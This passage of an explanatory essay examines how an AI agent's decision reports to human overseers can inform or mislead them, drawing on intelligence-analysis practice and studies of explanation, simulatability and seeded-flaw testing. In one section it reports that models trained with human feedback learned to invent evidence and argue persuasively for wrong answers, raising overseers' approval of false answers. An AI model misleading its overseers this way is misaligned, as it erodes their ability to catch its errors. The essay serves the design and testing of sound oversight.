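Professionals respond to such labels too. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review one student exercise each. Each exercise came with a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10, randomly labeled as coming from a colleague or an AI system. A list showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could find the fair score by counting. The fair score was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it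 too lenient.

| | Average distance from the fair score, human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Score too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%, when the score was too harsh. The label made no clear difference when the score was too lenient. The effect of a harsh AI score was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

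The researchers suggest that teachers corrected the harsh AI scores less because they saw the AI as competent. This is hard to reconcile with the teachers' ratings of the human grader as more able in both cases. The researchers also asked about ability only after the teachers had chosen a score. The label's effect was smaller than the errors teachers made anyway, since even with a human label they were more than a point away from a score they could have worked out by counting to five.

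Experts can also defer too little to AI. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information. This is a form of the mistake about numbers that Goldman describes, and the duty manager could easily make it too. If the manager remembers reading in a newspaper article that the nearby city had no trouble, and the agent cites the same article, the manager may feel that two sources agree.

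## How intelligence analysts brief decision-makers

A head of government relies heavily on experts to interpret intelligence. The evidence is secret, comes from sources the reader will never meet, and often concerns decisions that foreign leaders have not yet made. Analysts study this material full-time and condense it into briefings that a head of government may have only minutes to read.

In the United States they follow ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive usually called ICD 203. (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies.) The directive covers every analytic report, including the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment of a major question that opens with a few pages of *key judgments*. With some extra invented details, a briefing on the city's water might meet the main requirements like this:

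| Requirement | In the water example |
|---|---|
| Put the main message first | "Switching to chloramine could put lead in people's tap water." |
| Describe the sources | "This rests mainly on scale samples from 12 pipes." |
| Give the likelihood | "A release is very unlikely (about 10%)." |
| Give the confidence level in a separate sentence | "We have low confidence in that figure, because nobody has measured the scale in most of the city." |
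| State the assumptions, and what follows if they are wrong | "We assume the 12 pipes are typical. If they aren't, the risk could be much higher." |
| Assess alternative explanations | "The nearby city may have had no trouble because its pipes never had this scale." |
| Name signs that would change the judgment | "Lead in the water from test pipes would raise our estimate sharply." |
| Report changes and disagreements | "In March we put the chance at 5%. The city's consultant thinks it is below 1%." |

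Under ICD 203, analysts can't put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Likelihood is how probable an event is, while confidence depends on the evidence behind that estimate. You can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but you might also answer 50% to a question you know nothing about, with no confidence in the number.

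Under the directive, accuracy includes conveying the intended message to the reader. ODNI and the agencies grade samples of reports against the standards, but the grades measure whether analysts followed the rules, not what readers understood.

### What "serious possibility" means

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellites "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, a State Department official asked the CIA's Sherman Kent what odds the phrase meant. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

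Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that attached numbers to words. Their first version had 11 levels, which was finer than the evidence could support, so they cut it to five. "Probable", for instance, meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. Some colleagues laughed at the idea. Others, whom Kent calls "poets", thought a writer could convey only a general sense of the odds, and the poets mostly prevailed for the rest of the century. A survey by a colleague, Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement about "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. ICD 203 now has an official scale:

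| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A 10% risk of lead is "very unlikely" on this scale. On Kent's chart it would be "almost certainly not", which sounds like permission to go ahead. Kent saw that calling a 30% chance of something important "improbable" makes it sound negligible, even though it matters a great deal.

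The terms also don't match the thresholds in the duty manager's decision. The manager should switch now if the risk is below 1.5%, test the pipes if it is between 1.5% and 70%, and refuse if it is higher. "Almost no chance" includes risks on both sides of 1.5%, and "likely" includes risks on both sides of 70%, so the manager can't choose an option from either term alone.

Readers understand a probability term much better when its numerical range appears next to it. In 2019 Bonnie Wintle and colleagues tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. With words alone, people's interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. With the range in brackets after the word, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", they matched 66% of the time. A link to the full table, or a pop-up with the range, made little difference. In 2014 David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries took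 the probability terms in climate reports to mean something closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and that adding numbers reduced the error. An agent should therefore put the number in the sentence rather than behind a link.

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found that national security professionals who received numerical estimates were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering information first. This contradicts some analysts' worry that numbers will make leaders overconfident. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who estimated badly. This supports giving the duty manager a number, but not asking the manager to estimate one.

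### A "fair chance" at the Bay of Pigs

In early 1961 the CIA planned to land about a thousand Cuban exiles in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed forces, to evaluate the plan. On February 3 they sent the defense secretary a memorandum with 17 conclusions. They expected the landing to succeed if it met only light opposition, but they called the arrangements for supplies "marginal at best" and warned that, without a popular uprising or reinforcements, the Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead. Their last conclusion was that the plan "has a fair chance of ultimate success".

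David Gray, the officer who wrote the evaluation, said 15 years later that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) explains that Gray meant "fair chance" as a warning, like a C on a test. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara understood it that way, but the head of the Marine Corps thought the plan should have worked. The plan's supporters repeatedly cited the phrase in briefing materials, and Kennedy came to believe that the Chiefs had endorsed the invasion. When a forecasting company asked workshop participants what "fair chance" meant, their answers ranged from 15% to 75%, according to *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting*. The median was 60%, twice what Gray had meant.

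The phrase was also badly placed. The Chiefs put it at the end, just after a "favorable assessment" of the chances of *initial* success, so a reader in a hurry would have seen two encouraging remarks in a row. They were also judging a landing near the town of Trinidad, and the CIA later moved it to the Bay of Pigs. If software had tied the Chiefs' judgment to one exact plan, as a digest does for an agent's action, it would have flagged the change.

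A numerical estimate might not have stopped the invasion of Cuba. McNamara later said he had known the Chiefs thought the plan was unlikely to work, but had believed the United States would never get a better opportunity to overthrow Castro.

### How the caveats disappeared from the Iraq estimate

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies completed a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. Its conclusions appeared in the full text, in the key judgments at the front, and in an unclassified "white paper" that the CIA published that month. The qualifications were weaker in the key judgments than in the full text, and weaker still in the white paper.

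In the full text of the 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq, the agencies wrote, "We assess that Iraq has some BW agent" (BW is biological warfare). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) uses this and several other hedged statements as headings. In the key judgments, the estimate's five-page summary, the agencies wrote that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". This sentence omits "we assess" and claims that Iraq had weapons, which is more than having an agent that could be used in them. The committee concluded that it overstated both what analysts knew and what they believed. Few readers would have noticed the difference, since no more than six senators had read past the summary, according to a 2004 Washington Post report.

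The public version left out much more:

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Making chemical agents | "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" | "Baghdad has begun renewed production" |
| Chemical stockpile | The agencies admit they have "little specific information" | No such admission |
| Aluminum tubes, possibly for enriching uranium | State and Energy Department analysts think they are for ordinary rockets | "Some" specialists disagree, with no agency named |
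| Small drones | Air Force analysts doubt that Iraq built them mainly for chemical or biological attacks | No disagreement mentioned |

A news report reposted by the Global Policy Forum describes the first two changes and quotes the committee's conclusion that the white paper "misrepresented" the agencies' judgments to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* reports that officials expected the paper to represent the whole government, so they removed "we" for what they called stylistic reasons. Cutting "we assess that" shortens a sentence but makes a judgment read as a fact. An AI agent that summarizes its own summaries could easily make the same change without intending to mislead.

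Dissents were also obscured or omitted. State Department analysts doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, but in the estimate their doubts appeared in an annex about the aluminum tubes, far from the main passage on uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that some later reports omitted this dissent and that administration officials played down the disagreement about the tubes.

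Kent had dealt with this problem decades earlier. When readers insisted on speculative tables of another country's future weapons, the analysts printed a warning in red over the tables so that nobody could separate the two. An agent can do something similar by building the caveat into the claim. The caveat in "Twelve pipe samples suggest a 10% risk of lead" is harder to remove than one in a separate paragraph after "The risk of lead is 10%".

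But the estimate would still have been wrong with better wording. Inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and the committee concluded that most of the major key judgments overstated the evidence or weren't supported by it. Someone who read every caveat would still have concluded that Iraq probably had at least 100 metric tons of chemical agents.

To find out what had gone wrong, the committee's staff read about 15,000 pages of the agencies' assessments and the reports behind them. The staff later asked for any remaining evidence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions, and received more. An overseer can make the same request of an agent. The committee also asked for the president's daily briefs on Iraq's weapons, but the White House refused, so the committee couldn't fully determine whether leaders had received the agencies' judgments properly. The city can avoid this problem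 by keeping every report the agent sends.

The failure led to the current rules. As the National Intelligence University explains, the Iraq estimate was one of several in which analysts stated how confident they were without explaining why. In 2004 Congress ordered regular reviews of how reports express uncertainty, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007.

### Combining estimates from 40% to 95%

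In spring 2011 President Obama had to decide whether to raid a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where Osama bin Laden might be living. The head of the CIA team hunting bin Laden put the chance that he was there at 95%, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, put it at 60%. Most advisers were near 80%, and a "red team" told to be skeptical estimated 30% or 40%. Obama later said that such figures "disguised uncertainty" and were not useful.

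Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, think there was a logical way to use them. Imagine two urns of 100 marbles, one with 40 red marbles and the other with 80. If you can't tell the urns apart, your chance of drawing a red marble is 60%, the average of the two. For someone who has to act now, a range of estimates works the same way:

combined probability = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *wₙpₙ*

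Each *p* is one adviser's estimate and each *w* is its weight, which depends on the adviser's credibility. The weights add up to 1. If estimates of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% count equally, the result is 69%. If the red team's 40% counts half as much as the others, because the red team was supposed to lean low, the result is 73%. If the team leader's 95% also counts half, because people who have spent years on a hunt may see what they hope to see, the result returns to 69%.

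By their account, Obama settled on about 50%, which would give too much weight to the low estimates. *The Point Of Probabilities* disputes that reading of his words. Either way, the difference between 50% and 69% affects the decision only if the raid is worth ordering at 69% but not at 50%.

Averaging estimates is safe only if everyone has seen the same evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that one country will attack another. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30%. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40%. The average is 35%, but each analyst would raise their estimate after learning what the other knows. If the two findings are independent, Bayes' rule gives 84%. The duty manager could make this mistake by averaging the agent's estimate, based on the file, with one from a chemist who has cut open some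 pipes.

Morell said the advisers on bin Laden all had the same intelligence but disagreed because of their past experience. He had learned from working on the Iraq estimate to be careful with partial evidence. A single averaged figure would hide this, so a leader should probably get both the figure and a sentence on why the advisers disagree.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also want to replace vague statements of confidence with what they call *responsiveness*, which means how far an estimate might move if the decision-maker waits for more evidence. They describe three situations in which the chance that bin Laden is there is 70% today:

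| Situation | What analysts might think in a month |
|---|---|
| Little left to learn | 60%, 70% or 80%, all equally likely |
| Some new evidence coming | 80% (a 75% chance), 50% (a 20% chance) or 0% (a 5% chance) |
| Decisive evidence possible | 100% (a 35% chance), 70% (a 50% chance) or 0% (a 15% chance) |

In all three situations, the possible future estimates average 70%, because analysts who expect their estimate to rise should raise it now. But waiting is far more useful in the last situation than in the first. In the water example, the manager would know what to do after hearing "The risk is 10%, and a 90-day test would show whether it is nearer 0% or 100%," but not after hearing only "low confidence."

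Heard (2019), a CIA analyst writing under a pen name, objects in a review of Friedman's *War and Chance* that real decisions also depend on existing commitments, bureaucratic fights and domestic politics, and that work like Friedman's offers little on them. Heard still wants analysts to stop avoiding numbers.

### How close an analyst should be to the reader

Kent wrote in a 1949 book that analysts should be close enough to policymakers to get their guidance, but not so close that they lose their objectivity. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed the book that year, thought analysts should concentrate on helping elected leaders shape events. ICD 203 requires analysts to keep up with their readers' activities, schedules and priorities, but forbids them to shape a judgment to suit a policy.

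Analysts write more relevant reports when they are close to the people who read them. An analyst who never talks to the duty manager won't learn that the manager worries about dialysis patients. But readers can push for answers that nobody has. Kent describes officials who responded to "It is impossible to estimate" by asking what the analysts were paid for, or by hinting that they would go to somebody less qualified. The analysts usually gave in and added a string of "ifs".

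The Iraq estimate shows how hard it is to prove that analysts' closeness to decision-makers has distorted their judgment. The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressed analysts to change their views on Iraq's weapons. Democrats on the committee disagreed about the wider process. In a dissent quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, they called one meeting "clear evidence" that the administration had politicized the analysis. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft of the white paper dates from July 2002, before Congress had asked for the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. That doesn't prove anyone distorted the estimate, but analysts who know which answer officials want can be influenced without being asked for it.

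An AI agent can be closer to its reader than any analyst is. It may have a record of everything the manager has approved, and its developers may have trained it on similar approvals. As a precaution, it could estimate the risk from the file alone, before it sees anything about the manager. It could then use what it knows about the manager to choose which facts to include and how to explain them, but not to change the 10% estimate.

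### What an AI agent can borrow

An agent can easily adopt most of the analysts' written techniques. It can put its conclusion first, give a number beside each probability word, separate evidence from assumptions, and point out what has changed since its last report. It may follow these rules more consistently than a tired analyst.

Recorded dissent is harder to reproduce. The Energy Department's analysts could challenge the CIA about the aluminum tubes because they had their own specialists and didn't work for the CIA. A second copy of the agent would probably share its mistakes, so the dissent should come from a different model or from the chemist at another utility. Whoever writes the dissent should also control its wording, so that the agent can't reduce it to "some disagree".

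Analysts also have careers, so they may have to defend an estimate years later. An analyst who thinks somebody has distorted a report can complain in confidence to ODNI's independent ombuds. An AI agent may not remember last year's estimates, and a newer model may replace it before anyone learns whether they were right. The city would have to keep its own record of the estimates and how they turned out, and use it when choosing the next model.

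Follow-up questions could work better with an agent than with an analyst, because an agent can answer at any hour and look up any page of the file. But Kent discovered that "serious possibility" could be misread only because an official happened to ask about it in conversation and looked startled by the answer. If a manager just clicks "approve", the agent learns nothing about how the manager understood its report.

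Intelligence agencies also try to separate analysis from action, and by tradition their analysts inform decisions without interfering in them. But the water agent writes the briefing, recommends an option and then carries it out. The CIA was in a similar position in 1961, when it planned the invasion and then used the Chiefs' "fair chance" to argue for it. The city could assign the section on risks to a separate agent that has no part in proposing or making the switch.

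## Measuring whether an explanation informed the overseer

Suppose the city is choosing between two styles of decision report. It could easily ask its duty managers which style they prefer or how well they understood the decision, or count how many requests they approve. But each of these measures can rise while the managers' decisions get worse.

### Why people think they understand

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zippers and can openers. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated their understanding of 48 items. Next they wrote a step-by-step explanation of how each of four items works. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.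 They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before.

Psychologists call this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It affects experts and children too, and is larger for mechanisms than for movie plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. A manager who reads a report on chloramine is therefore most likely to overrate their understanding of how the chemical affects the pipes.

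People may be answering an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone, not how radio waves carry sound. A manager who says "I understand the switch" may mean they know which pump to start.

Reading an explanation can make an overseer more likely to overestimate their own understanding. According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, people are especially likely to overestimate what they have learned right after an explanation. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that readers who trust an AI system may mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one.

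Asking the manager to explain the chemistry before rating their understanding would probably lower the rating. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. A manager who has just failed to explain a zipper may feel less sure about lead dioxide, so a lower rating doesn't show which part of the report was unclear.

### Why satisfaction and approval mislead

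*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI system. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In most earlier studies the AI was much more accurate, so an explanation could improve people's results just by making them agree with the AI more often.

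On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer reached 88%. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects roughly canceled out. But on the book reviews, the explanations helped when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could see its mistakes for themselves.

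Explanations could make the AI's help seem more useful without making participants more accurate. On the law questions, 63% of those who saw one kind of expert-written explanation called the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

An approval rate is even less reliable if developers train the agent to raise it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the first model to score well with the second. The researchers gave 35 readers three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They used two versions of the training, based on different sets of ratings:

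| Wrong answers that readers accepted | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Ratings from general chatbot use | 46.7% | 70.2% |

Readers approved 6 to 9 percentage points more of the answers overall, but the models answered hardly any more questions correctly. The models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers, although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. A city that compared the models by approval rate would have picked the ones that misled its managers more often. These models were small and are now several generations old, so the numbers may differ for current ones.

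### Four tests, and what each needs for comparison

Several tests measure what the reader can do after reading. Here they run from the one furthest from the manager's decision to the closest:

| Test | What the manager does | Comparison group | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and teach-back | Explains in their own words what the switch could do | Managers who read a report on another subject | Whether they would use what they remember |
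| Forward simulation | Predicts what the agent will recommend for other cities | Managers who see the same cases without explanations | Whether the agent's recommendations are any good |
| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts what the agent would recommend here if the pipes were plastic | Managers who see the recommendation without the reasons | Whether the agent *should* change its mind |
| Decisions with known answers | Approves or refuses a mix of sound and flawed proposals | Managers who see the proposals without the reports | Whether they would catch other kinds of flaws |

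A recall test only requires the manager to state facts, such as the length of the pipe test. It is easier to pass without understanding than *teach-back*, in which the manager has to explain the matter as if to a colleague. The cancer patient who recalled the word "random" but misunderstood it would have passed a recall test and failed teach-back.

The comparison group matters because managers already know that lead is poisonous, and the report shouldn't get credit for that. Whoever writes the questions should also base them on the agent's file instead of the report. Otherwise a manager whose report never mentioned the pipe test could get a perfect score.

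### Predicting what a system will do

Forward simulation tests more than memory, because the person has to apply what they learned to new cases. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* to find out how accurate an explanation has to be before it helps.

Each of their 200 participants saw a series of jagged lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether a certain short stretch of the line had a peak or a valley. The stretch was in a different place each time, and the lines had many other peaks and valleys, so participants needed the explanation, a colored band that was supposed to mark the right stretch. Some participants saw the band in the correct place, while others saw it shifted so that it only partly overlapped the stretch. Everyone practiced on 20 lines with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more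 without feedback, where guessing would get half right.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who could state the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

The drop in prediction accuracy between 100% and 85% overlap could be due to chance. At 70%, people did little better than guessing, and reducing the overlap further had little effect. This suggests a threshold somewhere above 70%, below which a partly correct explanation is nearly useless. Yet 40% of the people given explanations with 70% overlap agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those given a perfect explanation. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct.

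Even a perfect explanation didn't help everyone. Of the 51 people who had one, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers correctly, while many of the others scored close to chance. Only 12 of those 23 could state the rule, and another nine described a wrong one. These nine may have learned to use the colored band without understanding the AI, or may just have found the pattern hard to put into words. They would have passed a prediction test but failed a teach-back test, so it is worth using both.

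Every participant saw some explanation, so the study can't show whether the poor ones were useless or misleading. The simulated AI was also never wrong, while a real agent can be wrong in a predictable way. If the water agent always underestimates the risk in cities with old pipes, a manager might learn to predict its recommendations perfectly and still approve every bad one.

### Changing one detail

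In counterfactual simulation, a person sees one decision and then predicts what the system would decide if some detail were different. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used this method to test language models' explanations of their own answers. They showed 28 people a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. The participants predicted first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

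Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the change could also have come from seeing the question a second time.

The result depended on how the question was altered. When the new question only added some background, people were right 76% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it. When it overturned an assumption, for example by replacing a king with a president, they were right only 36% of the time without the explanation and 40% with it. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but sometimes hurt when they contained a plausible detail that was irrelevant to it. The city's altered questions should therefore change details that matter to its decision, such as the age of the pipes or whether the clinic has a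 filter.

Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models in place of the human readers. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points on average and a stronger model's by about 15. The gap between these gains and the human readers' is striking, even though the averages cover explanations from three models and the people saw only GPT-4's. On the questions that people had answered, the AI reader made the same prediction as the person only about 60% of the time.

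A second study, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared different kinds of explanation for 1,204 pairs of questions, again with a language model as the reader. These are the gains in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, for the three models whose answers it had to predict:

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| The sentence that most influenced the answer | 10 to 17 |
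| A justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten fluently | 2 |
| The single most influential word or phrase | −1 to 1 |

Quoting a whole sentence of evidence was much more useful than rewriting the evidence to read well. The success of step-by-step reasoning is partly misleading. One model's reasoning improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by about 18. So about three-quarters of the gain seems to come from help with the question itself, and the rest from insight into that particular model.

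### A control with empty text

People may decide differently just because they read something, whatever it contained. To rule this out, a test needs a group that gets text of the same length and style but with no useful information. In the water example, some managers could get a well-written report about another city.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) included such a control in a study of short narratives that language models wrote about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Similar narratives had earlier scored between 4 and 4.8 out of 5 for qualities such as coherence and clarity. The reader, also a language model, saw a forecast and the data behind it and had to judge roughly how large the forecast's error was.

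| What the reader saw besides the data | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| The narrative for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| The narrative for a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The real narrative made readers slightly more confident, and the irrelevant one may have too. The narratives didn't reliably improve accuracy in any of the four other tasks Lukassen and colleagues ran. These results may not carry over to people. Lukassen and colleagues suspect that people could be more easily swayed by fluent writing, but people might also notice that a text was about the wrong week.

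### Simulated readers who don't need the report

AI readers are cheap to run, but they can pass a test without using the explanation if they already know the subject, as the simulated manager knew the chemistry.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how another program would classify short texts, such as biographies of dentists and surgeons. The program had misclassified half of the texts, so a model that always gave the true answer would match it 50% of the time. Without explanations or examples of the program's work, the models matched it more than 70% of the time on several sets of texts, so they must have been making many of the same mistakes on their own. Adding explanations changed few of their predictions.

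The researchers then hid the class names behind labels such as "Class_0", so that readers would have to learn from the explanations. This created another loophole. An "explanation" that only revealed that Class_0 meant "surgeon" beat all the real methods, even though it gave no information about how the program worked.

All the AI readers in this study were fairly small models, and stronger ones may make better use of explanations. Still, the city can copy both checks. First, it should have its simulated manager decide without a report. If the manager still picks the pipe test, it already had the chemistry knowledge, so its success with the report doesn't show that the report informed it. Second, the city should try a report that says only "Test first". If this scores as well as the 180-word report, the scoring rewards reports for giving away the answer.

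### Planting flaws in proposals

The test closest to the real decision is to give overseers proposals, some containing deliberate errors called *seeded flaws*, and record which proposals they approve. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands and the experiment with the consequence screen both worked this way.

Pistillo and colleagues point out that other industries routinely test people on cases with known answers. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. Clinical laboratories must test samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't, and they face sanctions if they do badly. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies measure how often people override flawed proposals on decisions the companies reserve for humans.

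A seeded flaw can test two things. If a proposal skips the pipe test and the report discloses the danger of lead, the flaw tests whether the manager understood the report. If the tester changes the lead risk from 10% to 1% in both the proposal and the report, the flaw tests whether the manager can catch a mistake that the agent hasn't detected. A good report might help a lot with the first kind of flaw and hardly at all with the second, so the city should count them separately.

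Reviewers who suspect a test tend to look harder, so the results probably overstate what they would catch on an ordinary day. To limit this, the city could plant flawed proposals among real ones over several months, with software that stops the planted ones from running. It would need quite a few, because someone who misses a quarter of all flaws will still catch ten in a row about 6% of the time.

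### A worked comparison of two reports

Suppose managers review 100 sound and 100 flawed proposals with each style of report:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound proposals approved | 90% | 80% |
| Flawed proposals approved | 70% | 30% |
| Overall approval rate | 80% | 55% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 75% |
| d-prime | 0.76 | 1.37 |

Report A gets many more approvals, but managers make better decisions with report B. The last row measures how well they can tell sound proposals from flawed ones, however willing they are to say yes. *D-prime* comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise:

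d-prime = z(share of sound proposals approved) − z(share of flawed proposals approved)

Here z(*p*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *p* of the area to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.282. The calculation is 1.282 − 0.524 = 0.76 for report A and 0.842 + 0.524 = 1.37 for report B.

The theory assumes that each proposal gives the manager some impression of how sound it is, and that the manager approves it if the impression is good enough. The impressions of sound proposals form one bell curve and those of flawed proposals form another, equally wide but lower on the scale. D-prime is the distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations. When d-prime is 0, the curves coincide and the manager can't tell sound proposals from flawed ones.

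A manager can become stricter or more lenient without changing d-prime. If managers using report B became lenient enough to approve 90% of sound proposals, as they do with report A, they would approve about 47% of the flawed ones, compared with 70% with report A.

The share of correct decisions, by contrast, depends on how many proposals are flawed. If only 30 in 1,000 are, managers would decide correctly 88% of the time with report A and 80% with report B, because report A suits people who approve nearly everything. With report B they would approve 12 fewer flawed proposals and refuse 97 more sound ones. Report B is therefore better if approving a flawed proposal is more than about eight times as bad as refusing a sound one, which may not be true for small dose changes. In the chloramine decision, a lead release loses 200 points and refusing a safe switch forgoes 10, so the ratio is 20 and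 report B is better.

In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the data behind some forecasts and asked the AI readers which forecasts were unreliable. Without narratives, the readers flagged 30% of the bad forecasts and 5% of the good ones. With narratives, they flagged only 15% of the bad ones but also fewer than 2% of the good ones, so d-prime hardly changed, falling from about 1.12 to 1.09. The narratives seem to have made the readers more willing to trust any forecast, without making them much worse at telling good from bad. That is still harmful when trusting a bad forecast has serious consequences, but asking the readers to be stricter might fix it, which wouldn't work if they had lost the ability to tell the difference.

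### When nobody knows the right answer

All of these decision tests need someone who knows which proposals are sound, and there may be no such person for the decisions where an agent would be most valuable.

One response is to test the agent's reports on questions that experts can already answer. People who know much less answer the questions from the reports, and the experts mark their answers. AI safety researchers call this *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the readers and that of the experts. The city could collect past changes of disinfectant that corrosion chemists now understand, and have its office staff decide each one from a report. If the staff mostly choose as the chemists would, the reports can bridge at least that gap in knowledge.

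Wen and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but their readers were limited by time rather than expertise. The readers had three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, while the people who determined the correct answers had no time limit.

A good test result may not hold when the gap between the agent and the overseer is wider. An office worker and a chemist share most of their concepts, but a more capable agent may rely on concepts that no human has. The agent may also have learned the answers to solved problems, or at least the standard way of explaining them, from its training text. Testers can also only plant flaws that they understand.

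The city could measure how quickly performance falls by testing engineers, duty managers and office staff on the same cases, but it can't safely assume the same trend holds for wider gaps. Baer and colleagues found a drop that was more sudden than gradual, with people falling almost to chance once the explanations were bad enough. Performance can also fall below chance. After one version of the training, Wen and colleagues' readers judged 58.5% of the answers wrongly.

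Seeded flaws can still help with unsolved problems, because a tester can know that a change makes a plan worse without knowing whether the original plan was right. Even if nobody knows the best way to phase in chloramine across a city, deleting the step that checks the sample pipes before the switch surely makes any plan worse. If managers approve the damaged plan as often as the original, they haven't learned from the report what that step was for.
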